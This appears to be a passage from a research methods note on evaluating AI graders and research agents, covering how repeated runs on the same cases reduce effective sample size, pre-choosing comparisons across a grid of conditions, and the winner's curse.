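These figures assume that every case is different. Running one case many times shows how the grader responds to that case, but not to others like it. If half of the variation in answers comes from differences between cases, 250 runs spread evenly over 25 cases provide only as much information as single runs of 45 different cases. The study of research agents avoided this problem by running most of its datasets once. It repeated 40 twice more to check consistency, and normally used only the first run of each dataset to calculate how often the agents reached each conclusion.

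With 36 combinations and several graders, some differences will look large by chance. The team should choose its main comparisons before it starts, such as the effect of the success rate on answers when ΔP is zero. It should retest any unexpected bias elsewhere in the grid on new cases, because effects singled out for their size tend to be overestimates (the winner's curse).
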